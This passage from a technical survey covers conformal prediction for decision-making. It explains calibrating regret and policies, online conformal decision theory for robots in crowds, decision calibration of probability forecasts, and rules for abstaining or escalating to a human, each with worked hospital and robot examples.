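Enlarging an ellipsoid can change the plan, so the certificate may not hold more often as the ellipsoid grows. Hu and colleagues get an exact guarantee by repeating the calibration for every possible outcome of the new case, much as RAC does. The final set contains every outcome for which the certificate would hold, so it has 90% coverage after all, but it may not be an ellipsoid.

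*Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) calibrates regret, the extra cost of a plan compared with the best plan in hindsight. The simplest method is to pick the best plan for the forecast costs, record its regret in past cases and set a conformal threshold on that regret. This limits the regret of the forecast's plan but can't help find a better one. Suppose the forecast favours route A over route B. Among the outcomes where A's regret is below the threshold, there is no limit on how much slower B can be than A, so B's worst-case regret is infinite and A is always chosen.

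They solve this by calibrating SPO+, an upper bound on regret that also grows when B turns out much slower than forecast. Suppose A is forecast to be 3 minutes faster and the calibrated threshold is 10 minutes. The set then shifts by twice the forecast gap, so it includes outcomes in which B is up to 10 − 6 = 4 minutes faster or up to 10 + 6 = 16 minutes slower. Sending every vehicle by route A has a worst-case regret of 4 minutes per vehicle, and sending one in five by route B reduces it to 3.2 minutes. If the forecast gap were 5 minutes or more, the set would contain no outcome in which B is faster, so there would be no reason to send vehicles that way.

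Zhao and colleagues tried this on a problem of filling a limited capacity with the most valuable combination of goods. Allowing mixed plans, like the split between routes, lowered the average regret in the worst 5% of cases by 13.1% compared with following the forecast. When they allowed only unmixed plans, the method changed just 10% of the decisions.

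## Can a policy be calibrated without a prediction set?

Conformal risk control uses past cases to choose one setting and assumes that new cases resemble them. A robot crossing a busy square can't rely on this assumption, because the crowd changes from minute to minute and people react to the robot. In *Conformal Decision Theory*, Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) instead adjust the policy after every decision, according to the loss it caused. Their method doesn't need a prediction set, and its guarantee makes no assumption about where the data come from.

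### The update rule

The agent has a family of policies indexed by a number λ, with higher values meaning bolder decisions. (In conformal risk control, a higher λ meant more caution.) It also chooses a tolerated average loss ε and a step size η. After each decision it observes the loss, a number between 0 and 1, and sets

new λ = old λ + η(ε − loss).

Suppose the hospital sends a patient home if the model's probability of Normal is above 1 − λ, and otherwise orders Additional Testing. The loss is 1 if the hospital sends home someone who is ill, and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, each ill patient sent home lowers λ by 0.095, and every other patient raises it by 0.005. One harmful decision therefore cancels the increase from 19 harmless ones, so λ holds steady when one decision in 20 is harmful, which is the tolerated 5%.

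### Why the average loss stays bounded

The method works only if the family contains a policy that is cautious enough. Lekeufack and colleagues call a family "eventually safe" if, for some λ_safe, ε_safe and K, keeping λ at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row keeps the average loss over those steps at or below ε_safe, whatever happens. The guarantee requires ε_safe to be at most ε. K can be above 1 because a robot may need several steps to change course. In the hospital example, λ_safe = 0 and K = 1, because at λ = 0 every patient gets the test and the loss is zero.

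If λ starts at λ₁, no lower than λ_safe − η, the average loss after t steps (for any t from K onwards) is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t.

The proof is short.

1. Add up all the updates. The total change in λ after t steps is η times the sum of (ε − loss), so the average loss equals ε + (λ₁ − λ_{t+1})/(ηt). The average can be far above ε only if λ has fallen a long way.
2. λ can't fall below λ_safe − Kη. One update moves it by at most η, so before first crossing that line it must have spent K steps below λ_safe. Over those K steps the average loss was at most ε, so they can't have lowered λ overall. It must then have been below the line K steps earlier, which contradicts this being the first time.
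3. So λ₁ − λ_{t+1} is at most λ₁ − λ_safe + Kη. Dividing by ηt gives the bound.

If the hospital starts at λ = 1, where it sends everyone home, the starting distance from the safe value is 1 and the bound is 0.05 + 11/t. That is 0.16 after 100 patients and 0.061 after 1,000.

The worst case comes close to the bound. Suppose the model is certain that every patient is healthy, but all of them are ill. The hospital sends the first 11 patients home before λ drops below zero. After that, it sends home about one in every 20, for a total of 15 of the first 100.

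A larger step size tightens the bound. With η = 1, the limit after 100 patients is 0.07 instead of 0.16. But a single harmful decision then lowers λ by 0.95, so one patient can move the hospital from sending almost everyone home to testing almost everyone. With a constant step size, λ also never settles, even if the patients come from a stable population. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that in the related problem of setting a prediction set's threshold, the threshold does settle on the right value if the steps shrink suitably and the data are independent draws from one distribution.

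The proof only requires a case's loss to be low once λ is low enough, whereas conformal risk control requires the loss to fall as caution increases.

### Uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, is the special case of the update rule above in which λ is the miscoverage level of a prediction set and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. ACI changes this level so that the next set is larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a hit. Over time the share of misses approaches the target on any sequence of data. As *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains, this guarantee on the average over all cases replaces the usual probability guarantee for each one.

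Lekeufack and colleagues argue that counting misses makes an agent too cautious, because many misses have no effect on the decision. If the set is {COVID-19, Lung Opacity} and the patient has pneumonia, ACI records a miss and enlarges the next set. But the doctor ordered Additional Testing, which is worth 7 for pneumonia, so the miss did little harm.

The problem is worse for a robot in a crowd because its prediction sets have to cover the movements of everyone in view at once. When the forecast for a distant pedestrian is wrong, ACI enlarges the sets around everyone, and the sets around people who were never near the robot's path may now block it. A controller that uses only the robot's distance from the nearest person isn't affected by that error.

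To test this, they put a virtual robot into an overhead video of people crossing the Stanford campus, taken from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The robot planned a path to its goal and earned a reward for keeping away from people's predicted positions. λ was the weight on that reward, so a higher λ meant more caution in this test, and the sign of the update changed to match. The target was an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person.

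| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Closest approach | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | none | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | yes |
| ACI | 0 | 27.2 s | 0.08 m | yes |
| ACI | 0.01 | 26.7 s | 0.80 m | yes |
| ACI | 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | yes |
| Conformal controller | 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | yes |
| Conformal controller | 100 | 17.4 s | 1.14 m | no |
| Conformal controller | 500 | 17.3 s | 1.12 m | no |
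| Conformal controller | 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | no |
| Constant high caution | none | never arrives | 2.27 m | no |

The conformal controller was faster than ACI at every step size, and it also avoided collisions at step sizes of 100 and above. (The two methods' step sizes aren't comparable because they multiply different quantities.) Lekeufack and colleagues warn that with a step size near zero, the robot is barely penalized for getting close to people and collides. The smallest step size they report for the controller, 50, was already too low to prevent collisions.

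The robot using ACI collided with pedestrians either because the prediction sets grew too slowly for it to swerve in time, or because they grew so large that it had no path left and had to stand still while people walked into it. The second kind of collision is partly an artefact of the simulation, because the pedestrians' movements are recordings and can't respond to the robot.

The guarantee also doesn't explain the good results. Every planner in the table met the target on average, including the one with no avoidance, which kept an average distance of 4.1 metres, twice the target, and still hit someone. The controller's robot stayed safe because λ rose quickly when someone came close, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that λ will rise quickly enough. The results also come from a single video with one start and one goal.

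Later work suggests that ACI's trouble comes partly from how the planner uses the sets. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) penalises paths that enter the prediction sets instead of forbidding them. The robot then checks its planned path against the sets before moving, and if the path fails, it looks for a backup manoeuvre, such as slowing down. In simulated crowds of 4 to 12 people, with ten trials per setting, this robot reached its goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%. An ACI-based planner rarely collided, but when eight people walked towards the robot, it took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never arrived within the time limit.

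Guo and colleagues also compared calibration methods in a crowd of eight people moving in all directions. The ACI planner succeeded in 20% of trials, because its sets repeatedly grew to infinity and left no feasible path. With their own method, the robot succeeded in every trial and took half as long, but it collided in 20% of trials, compared with 10% for ACI. So an agent can ignore much of the irrelevant uncertainty without giving up prediction sets.

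### A conveyor belt and a trading agent

In the factory simulation, a robot picks items off a conveyor belt moving at speed λ. The robot attempts about 10√λ grasps per step, and each fails with probability 0.2λ. The agent has to keep the share of failed grasps at or below 5% without knowing these formulas.

The best permitted speed is therefore 0.25, which gives about 4.75 successful grasps per step. Full speed would give 8, with a failure rate of 20%. Over 1,000 runs of 2,000 steps, the conformal controller did as well as an agent that knew the best permitted speed in advance. A standard learning algorithm that maximised successful grasps made more of them than the controller but exceeded the limit. Another that minimised failures learned too slowly and also exceeded it.

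The trading agent receives a forecast of a simulated stock's return each hour and builds an interval around it. It buys if the whole interval is above zero, sells short if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise does nothing. This policy uses a set, but λ, which sets the interval's width, is calibrated to money lost instead of coverage. The limit was 25% a year, counting losing trades without subtracting the gains from winning ones. That is a tight limit. With the simulation's yearly volatility of 20%, an agent with no skill that traded every hour would lose about 335% a year by this measure, so to stay within the limit it could trade in only about one hour in 13.

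Over 100 simulations of five years each, the controller stayed within the limit whether the forecasts were slightly useful (a correlation of 0.1 with the true returns) or slightly misleading (−0.05). With useful forecasts, only a strategy that traded on every forecast earned more, and it broke the limit. ACI, with a coverage target of 90%, lost far less than the limit allowed but earned less than the controller. However, 90% coverage doesn't correspond to a 25% loss limit, and a lower target would have let ACI trade more often. With the controller, the investor can state the limit in money and doesn't have to search for the coverage level that matches it.

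### What an average leaves open

The guarantee covers only the average loss so far, so harmful decisions can still come in clusters. Suppose the hospital sees 1,900 patients without making a harmful decision. λ rises by 0.005 each time, or 9.5 in total. If the model then starts to fail, the hospital can send home 100 ill patients in a row before λ returns to its starting value, and the harm rate over all 2,000 patients will still be the tolerated 5%.

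The hospital can prevent this run by capping λ at 1, where it already sends everyone home. The bound still holds, because the cap only lowers λ and has no effect near the safe value. With the cap, the longest run of harmful decisions is 11.

ACI has the same weakness. *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting* (2024) points out that even a useless predictor that switches at random between the empty set and the set of all outcomes can meet its target. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) adds that the long-run frequency doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any individual time. However, Angelopoulos and colleagues note in their textbook that a long-run average is generally the best one can hope for without assumptions about the data. A guarantee for the next decision requires an assumption about how the next case relates to the earlier ones.

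A policy can also meet its target for average loss without preventing harm, if the loss measures something else. Huriot and Sibai (2024), in *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors*, used conformal decision theory to steer a robot through scenes from the same drone dataset. Here λ loosens or tightens a constraint that keeps the robot away from people, and the loss measures how much looser this constraint was than one based on people's true movements. A negative target therefore requires the constraint to be stricter, on average, than the one based on true movements. In one scene the average loss ended within 0.02 of the target every time, but the collisions followed no steady pattern. The robot was in collision for no frames of the video at targets of −0.4 and −0.2, four frames at 0, none at 0.2 and 18 at 0.4. Without any adjustment it was in collision for 14 frames.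 With perfect forecasts it was still in collision for 13, because it couldn't follow its planned speeds exactly. Huriot and Sibai say that their approach does not guarantee collision avoidance.

In another scene, 13 frames had collisions without adjustment. Adjustment with a smaller step size reduced that to six, and a larger step size reduced it to two or three. Above a step size of 1, though, the constraints sometimes became impossible to satisfy.

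Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, object that robots near people need a safety guarantee at each time step. They calibrate a safety margin on simulated encounters, then train a neural network to predict the right margin for each situation. In crowds simulated from real pedestrian data, their robot collided in 3.0% of runs and reached its goal in 84.8%. A robot that ignored uncertainty about people's behaviour collided in 38.8% and reached its goal in 96.4%. Their theorem covers the calibrated margins, not the network's predictions of them. Even a sound guarantee for each step can leave a lot of risk over a whole trip. If the steps are independent, a 1% chance of a violation at each of 80 steps gives a 55% chance of at least one.

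The method also requires observed losses. If a patient goes home with pneumonia and the hospital never finds out, it records a loss of zero, raises λ and sends more people home.

Calibrating a policy also requires that a safe enough policy exists. One always exists for prediction sets, because the predictor can return every outcome, but for actions it depends on the loss. With the loss (10 − utility)/10, even the most cautious policy, testing everyone, can have an average loss of 0.6, so no lower target can be guaranteed. Similarly, a robot surrounded by people may have no safe move. Guo and colleagues account for this explicitly by adding to their bound the share of steps at which the robot found no manoeuvre that passed the check.

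The theorem covers only the loss it controls, not other aspects of the agent's performance. A hospital could satisfy it by testing everyone, for example. The update raises λ whenever losses are below the target, so the agent won't stay at maximum caution unnecessarily, but less cautious actions aren't always more useful. Lekeufack and colleagues suggest choosing the action with the highest predicted utility among those whose predicted loss is at most λ, but acknowledge that they have no guarantee on utility.

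### Calibrating a policy before using it

A hospital may not want to adjust λ by making mistakes on live patients. If it has past cases that are exchangeable with the new ones, it can use the batch version, which sets λ once using the calibration rule of conformal risk control. The guarantee, like that of conformal risk control, requires that bolder settings of λ never reduce a loss.

The batch version requires the loss at every λ, including for decisions nobody took. The hospital can calculate these losses from the patient's true condition and the utility table, but a robot designer usually can't, because people would have walked differently if the robot had behaved differently.

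*NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) applies batch calibration to a case where these alternatives can be computed. A language model turns a written requirement for a vehicle into several formal versions, and the system builds a controller that satisfies the k most frequent versions together, or declines if it can't. Calibration sets k so that the probability of issuing a controller that violates the intended requirement is at most α. This is the joint probability of issuing a controller and that controller being wrong, so a system that declines 95% of requests and gets the other 5% all wrong would meet a 5% limit.

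Changing the policy can also invalidate the data used to calibrate it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) gives an example in which a controller is certain to stay safe while it generates the calibration data. Adding the safety margin calculated from those data changes how the controller moves, and it is then certain to become unsafe.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy, whose expected loss is known to be within the limit, and a new policy that should perform better but may not be safe. Both choose actions at random with known probabilities. The method caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The resulting policy ranges from the safe policy at low β to the new policy at high β.

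Suppose all patients look alike to the model. The safe policy sends 10% of them home and tests the rest, while the new policy would send 80% home. With β = 2, the probability of going home is capped at 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The new policy's probability of a test is also 0.2, well under its cap, so rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 sends half of the patients home.

The hospital can estimate the harm from this without trying it. Suppose it has records of 1,000 patients under the safe policy, which sent 100 of them home, and ten of those 100 were ill. If the hospital sends home 50% of patients instead of 10%, each of those ten cases counts five times. The method also adds one imaginary patient with the largest weight and the largest loss, to allow for the next patient. The estimated loss is then (10 × 5 + 5)/(1,000 + 5), or 5.5%, which is too high if the limit is 5%. The method raises β from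 a low value and stops before the estimate first exceeds the limit. Here it stops at about β = 1.68, with 46% of patients going home. With only 100 records in the same proportions, it would stop at 26%.

Stopping at the first failure makes a bad setting less likely to pass by luck, which is a problem for conformal risk control when losses can rise. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most an amount that depends on how much β changes when one past case is replaced. If the limit is 5%, the largest loss is 1 and β changes by 1% on average, the expected loss is at most about 6%. The theorem uses exact weights, but these are too slow to compute after several rounds of improvement, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them in practice.

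In one experiment, a model chose which data to collect next for three prediction tasks, with some choices forbidden. The method kept the share of forbidden choices at its 20% target while the model's errors fell, in some cases to below their level without the constraint. In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Limiting that share to somewhat above 60% slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

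However, an infeasible sequence only wastes time, and few hospitals would accept a limit of 60%, or even 20%, for serious harm. The guarantee is also an average over patients, like marginal coverage, and it no longer applies if the mix of patients changes. The online update keeps its guarantee through such a change, but it adjusts only after some of the harm has happened.

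## When is a probability forecast more useful than a set?

Instead of a prediction set, a hospital can give the doctor a probability for every condition. The doctor can then best respond, which means choosing the action that would have the highest expected utility if the probabilities were correct. Models often get these probabilities wrong, so the case for best response depends on what the hospital can guarantee about them.

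### Calibrated forecasts

A forecast is calibrated if, among patients who receive the same probabilities, each condition is as common as those probabilities imply. If f(x) denotes the forecast, this means that P(Y = y | f(X) = p) = p(y) for every forecast p and condition y. For example, among patients with a forecast of 0.70 for Normal and 0.30 for Pneumonia, 70% must be healthy and 30% have pneumonia.

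For these patients, No Action has an average utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.0, the same value the doctor would compute from the forecast. The two values match for every action and every forecast, so best response has the highest average utility of all policies that choose an action from the forecast alone. Kiyani and colleagues trace this result to Foster and Vohra in 1997. It holds for any utility table, so the forecaster doesn't need to know what the doctor values.

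A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, point out that a model that predicts the population averages for everyone is perfectly calibrated. If half of the patients are healthy and half have pneumonia, a doctor using that model would give everyone Antibiotics, for an average utility of 6. A model that could tell the two groups apart would allow an average of 10.

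### Two patients with the same set

Suppose a label enters the prediction set if its probability is at least 0.28, as in the first example. Patient A has a forecast of 0.70 for Normal and 0.30 for Pneumonia, and patient B has the reverse. Both get the set {Normal, Pneumonia}. If the forecasts are calibrated and the two kinds of patient are equally common, the expected utilities are as follows.

| Policy | Patient A | Patient B | Average |
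|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the forecast | No Action, 7.0 | Antibiotics, 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Best single action for the set | Antibiotics, 4.4 | Antibiotics, 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Maximin over the set | Additional Testing, 4.9 | Additional Testing, 6.1 | 5.5 |

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) proposes the benchmark in the middle row for people who rely on sets. It assumes an agent who knows how often each outcome occurs with each set but nothing else about the case. Maximin's caution accounts for 0.5 of the gap between best response and maximin. The other 1.3 comes from giving the doctor the set instead of the forecast, and no decision rule can recover it.

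An agent who maximises value at risk with α = 0.1 would choose Additional Testing for both patients, so the forecast wouldn't change the decision.

A set tailored to one utility table can also be of little use with another. The unclear patient from the RAC example has probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.06 and 0.04 for Normal, Pneumonia, COVID-19 and Lung Opacity. At high coverage, RAC gives this patient all four labels because the hospital can order more tests. If the hospital sends the set to a clinic that has no further tests, Antibiotics and Quarantine tie under maximin, since both have a worst-case utility of 2. With the forecast, the clinic could calculate that Antibiotics has an expected utility of 5.34 and Quarantine only 2.96.

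### Too many forecasts to check

To check calibration, the hospital has to compare each distinct forecast with the outcomes of the patients who received it. If it rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 286 possible forecasts for four conditions and about 20 million for 20 conditions. Most of those 20 million would never come up twice. Gopalan and colleagues prove that even telling a perfectly calibrated model from a badly calibrated one can take a number of cases that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

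Even a forecast for a single yes-or-no outcome is hard to check if its values rarely repeat. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, show that a perfectly calibrated model can then look badly calibrated in a sample of any size, because each forecast value is compared with only one outcome. They suggest that users coarsen the forecast and then choose the best action for the coarsened value, which makes the guarantee testable.

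A cheaper requirement is class-wise calibration, which checks each label's probability on its own. Among patients with a 50% forecast of pneumonia, half must have it, whatever the other probabilities are. But this can fail badly when a decision depends on several labels. Suppose there are three equally large groups of patients:

- The first has a forecast of 50% Normal and 50% Pneumonia, and everyone in it is healthy.
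- The second has 50% Pneumonia and 50% COVID-19, and everyone has pneumonia.
- The third has 50% COVID-19 and 50% Normal, and everyone has COVID-19.

Every 50% forecast is right half the time, so the model is class-wise calibrated. A doctor who best responds to the forecasts gives Antibiotics to the first group and expects an average utility of 6, but the actual utility is 2.

### Decision calibration

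Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, argue that forecasts need to be right only in ways that affect decisions. Their condition, decision calibration, is defined for a chosen collection of loss tables. When a user follows the best-response rule for any table in the collection, the average loss computed from the forecasts must equal the true average loss, both under that table and under every other table in the collection.

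This assures each user that the best response to their own table does at least as well as the best response to any other table in the collection with the same actions. It also lets them know the average loss in advance, which matters for a hospital that never learns what happened to many of its patients.

If every user has at most K actions, the number of cases required is polynomial in K and in the number of outcomes. On skin lesion and ImageNet photographs, Zhao and colleagues' recalibration improved decisions and made loss estimates more accurate than existing methods did. But Gopalan and colleagues show that covering every possible table with K actions is computationally hard, even with enough data.

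A hospital with one known table has a much easier task. It can group patients by their best response and check that, within each group, the average forecast matches the actual frequencies of the conditions. Four actions give four groups instead of 286. The class-wise calibrated model above fails this check, because the group that gets Antibiotics has an average forecast of 50% Normal, but all of its patients are healthy.

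Decision calibration still allows errors within a group. Suppose half of the patients whose best response is No Action have a 60% forecast of Normal and the other half have 90%, with Pneumonia making up the rest. The actual rates could be 50% and 100%, since the average is 75% either way. Antibiotics would then give the patients with the 60% forecast an average utility of 6, compared with 5 for No Action. But the actual rates could also be 70% and 80%, in which case switching the same patients to Antibiotics would lower their average utility from 7 to 4.4.

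### Acting on a partly calibrated forecast

*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) works out what an agent should do when it knows only that the forecasts pass certain calibration checks. The agent applies Γ-maximin over every relationship between forecasts and true frequencies that passes those checks.

The optimal policy is provably always a best response, but not necessarily to the forecast itself. The agent solves a convex optimisation problem to find the least favourable probabilities that the checks allow, then best responds to those.

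Suppose the hospital knows only that its forecasts are right on average over all patients. Half of the patients have a forecast of 90% Normal and 10% Pneumonia, and the other half have the reverse. The average forecast of Normal is 50%, so the robust policy ignores the individual forecasts and gives everyone Antibiotics, which guarantees an average utility of 6. Best response would average 9.1 if the individual forecasts were right. But it is also consistent with that average for the first half to all have pneumonia and the second half to all be healthy, and best response would then average 1.

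If the hospital instead calibrates within several bins of forecasts, the robust policy best responds to the average forecast in each bin.

Best response becomes optimal as soon as the forecasts are decision calibrated for the agent's utility table, and it stays optimal if the hospital adds more checks. Within each group that gets the same action, the true frequencies average out to the forecast, so the average utility is what the forecast implies. Best response therefore has the same average utility, V, under every relationship that passes the checks. One of these is that all the forecasts are exactly right, in which case no policy can do better than V. So no policy has a worst case above V.

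Best response is therefore the safest policy, though another policy might do better for the actual patients. In the example with 60% and 90% forecasts, some patients might do better with Antibiotics, but a doctor who switched them would be guessing which way the forecasts were wrong. The theorem also assumes that the agent cares only about expected utility and that the checks hold exactly.

Kiyani and colleagues tested the robust policy on two datasets, one for deciding how many staff to provide for a bike-sharing service and the other for deciding how much to invest in housing. They used neural networks trained to minimise squared error. If a network's last layer is linear, this training makes its errors uncorrelated with its forecasts, which provides a weak form of calibration without an extra step.

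| Data and policy | Average utility, ordinary test data | Average utility, policy's own worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Bike sharing, best response | 0.474 | 0.393 |
| Bike sharing, robust policy | 0.463 | 0.410 |
| Housing, best response | 0.216 | 0.155 |
| Housing, robust policy | 0.207 | 0.164 |

The robust policy performed 2–4% worse on ordinary data and 4–6% better in the worst case. The worst cases were constructed from the theory, so the experiment doesn't show how often real data shift that unfavourably.

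### One forecast for many users

*High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) describes an event planner who earns $100 from a picnic if it stays dry and loses $900 if it rains. The planner should cancel if the chance of rain is above 10%. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella might have a threshold of 50%. If the forecast is 20%, the planner cancels and the other person leaves the umbrella at home. A 90% prediction set would have to be {dry, rain}. The planner would still cancel under maximin, but the set doesn't help the other person decide about the umbrella, because either choice could turn out wrong.

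Researchers measure how well a forecaster serves such users by the users' swap regret. A user has swap regret if they would have done better by consistently replacing one action with another, such as giving antibiotics to everyone they sent home. *Online Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) contrasts this with external regret, which compares the user's choices only with taking the same action every time. Like conformal decision theory, much of this work makes no assumption about where the outcomes come from.

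*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that forecasts are calibrated exactly when best responding to them leaves no regret for any bounded utility function. But full calibration takes a very long time. Fishelson and Mohri's algorithm brings the average error below ε in d^O(1/ε) rounds for d outcomes, which is faster than all earlier methods when there are many outcomes. If the constant in the exponent were 1, reaching an error of 0.1 with 1,000 outcomes would take 10³⁰ rounds. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025) proves that no algorithm can do this in a number of rounds polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

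Forecasters can do better by aiming for low swap regret directly. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) requires forecasts to be unbiased only within groups of cases that could share a best response. With more than two dimensions, its guarantees hold only if users deviate slightly from exact best response. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition. For d-dimensional forecasts and utilities between 0 and 1, its forecaster keeps the average swap regret of every user with at most k actions to around d√(k ln T / T) after T rounds, ignoring constants and a factor for how sensitive the utilities are to the forecast.

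The forecaster needs to know only k, not anyone's utilities. With four actions and d = 4, the formula gives 0.24 after 10,000 patients and 0.03 after a million, so the guarantee is weak for a single hospital. The algorithm is also far too slow with many dimensions. Rivkin and colleagues show that removing the dependence on k would imply a breakthrough on full calibration.

If the forecaster knows the users, it can tailor its forecasts to their decisions. Bechavod and colleagues' method does this even for users with their own constraints, such as a budget or a production quota, and the bias grows only logarithmically with the number of users.

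Low swap regret guarantees less than full calibration does. In the example with 60% and 90% forecasts, moving everyone from No Action to Antibiotics would lower average utility from 7.5 to 4, so the doctor has no swap regret. Yet if the actual rates are 50% and 100%, the doctor would do better by treating only the patients with the 60% forecast.

One prediction set with 90% coverage gives every user a valid maximin certificate, whatever their utilities, and the forecaster doesn't need to know who the users are. But some certificates may be too low to be useful, and users have no guarantee that their actions were the best available.

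*The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that, under a smoothness condition, low swap regret in choosing the set's threshold implies the right coverage among the cases that share each threshold, and vice versa. However, this regret concerns the choice of threshold, not the choice of treatment.

### Conformal predictive distributions

*Conformal predictive decision making* (Vovk and Bendtsen, 2017) combines features of probability forecasts and set-valued predictions. It uses conformal predictive distributions, which give a whole distribution for a numerical outcome, with a guarantee similar to that of conformal sets. For example, the outcome falls in the lowest tenth of its predicted distribution 10% of the time, averaged over cases.

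A diagnosis isn't a number, but the utility of a treatment is. Their method therefore works as follows.

1. Take one action and replace each past patient's condition with the utility that the action would have had.
2. Build a conformal predictive distribution for the new patient's utility under that action.
3. Compute its average, repeat for the other actions and pick the action with the highest average.

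In a common version, the distribution is roughly the predicted utility plus each past prediction error. If the model predicts 7 for Antibiotics and past utilities differed from their predictions by −5, 0 and +2, the distribution has the values 2, 7 and 9. Its average is 6, which corrects for the model's tendency to predict too high.

Vovk and Bendtsen tried the method on mushrooms, with a utility of 1 for eating an edible one, −10 for eating a poisonous one and 1 for leaving a poisonous one. Eating is worthwhile only if the mushroom is more than 11/12 likely to be edible. With between 4 and 20 training examples, their method had a higher average utility than eating every mushroom the model classed as edible, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew. That policy is easy to beat because it ignores how harmful the poison is, so choosing the action with the highest expected utility under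 any reasonable probabilities would also have helped.

Vovk and Bendtsen prove that, with enough independent data from one distribution, their method's choices become as good as those of an agent who knows the true probabilities, but they give no guarantee for decisions in small samples. The conformal guarantee applies to each action's distribution separately, so an action may rank first only because its average utility is too high by chance. They warn that this risk grows with the number of actions. Like RAC's sets, the distributions depend on the utility table, so users with different utilities can't share them.

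### Rare conditions with large losses

A calibration error of a few percentage points or less can be large relative to the probability of a rare condition. Suppose the model gives 1,000 patients a 99.8% chance of being healthy and a 0.2% chance of COVID-19, but 1.2% of them actually have COVID-19. The error is only one percentage point. With the original utilities, No Action averages 9.88 instead of the expected 9.98, which hardly matters. If sending home a patient with COVID-19 has a utility of −1,000, the doctor expects an average of 7.98 and gets −2.12, while Additional Testing would have given about 4. This is consistent with Foster and Hart's bound on regret, which grows in proportion to the range of the utilities.

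Even perfect calibration doesn't limit the share of COVID-19 patients who are sent home, because calibration is measured among patients with the same forecast, not among patients with the same true condition. If 90% of patients are healthy and everyone gets the same calibrated forecast, best response sends every patient home. In the X-ray experiment, best response sent most of the COVID-19 patients home.

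Switching to a set doesn't necessarily prevent this. The 1,000 patients would probably get the set {Normal}, and a doctor following maximin would send them home too. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, the doctor would order the test even at α = 1%, because the rule accounts for the worst outcome outside the set.

A hospital that uses conformal sets usually has the probability forecast too, so it can choose the action with the highest expected utility under the forecast and use separate calibration data to certify a lower bound on the resulting utility. This bound may be lower than RAC's, because the actions are chosen to maximize expected utility rather than the bound.

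## When should the agent abstain or hand the case to a human?

An agent that finds none of its options good enough can decline to act, or escalate the case to a more reliable and more expensive decision maker, usually a human. With a prediction set, there are three natural triggers for this. The system could escalate when

- the set contains more than one label;
- more than one action survives a rule such as maximality; or
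- the best available certificate is worse than what escalation offers.

### How the triggers differ

Suppose a specialist's opinion on a patient is worth 6 on the scale of the X-ray table, after subtracting the value of the specialist's time. The hospital has all four treatments, but a small clinic has only No Action and Antibiotics. The film recommender gains the film's rating minus 3 if it recommends the film, and 0 if it doesn't. Asking a human editor is worth 0.5.

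| Case | Labels | Actions left | Certificate | Worth of escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, {4, 5} | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Hospital, {Pneumonia, COVID-19} | 2 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Hospital, {Normal, Pneumonia} | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Clinic, {COVID-19} | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A system that counts labels would ask the editor about the film, although recommending it is better than not recommending it at either rating. A system that counts actions would recommend the film but would call the specialist for {Pneumonia, COVID-19}, which is unnecessary because Additional Testing guarantees 7 if the set is right. At the clinic, the diagnosis is known to be COVID-19 and Antibiotics is clearly the better of the two actions, so neither system would escalate. But Antibiotics is worth only 3 to this patient, so the clinic should send the patient elsewhere. Only comparing certificates gives a sensible answer in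 all four cases.

That comparison is maximin with one more action, "escalate", which is worth 6 whatever the condition. It requires the hospital to assign a value to escalation, while rules based on the number of labels don't. But a hospital that escalates every set with two labels has implicitly decided that the specialist is always worth the cost.

### Errors among single-label sets

Many systems act on single-label sets and escalate the rest. Even with 90% coverage, those single labels can be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with two possible labels, and the sets miss the true label in 100 of them. If 700 sets contain one label and 300 contain both, all 100 misses fall among the 700, because a set with both labels can't miss. The system is then wrong on 14.3% of the cases it acts on.

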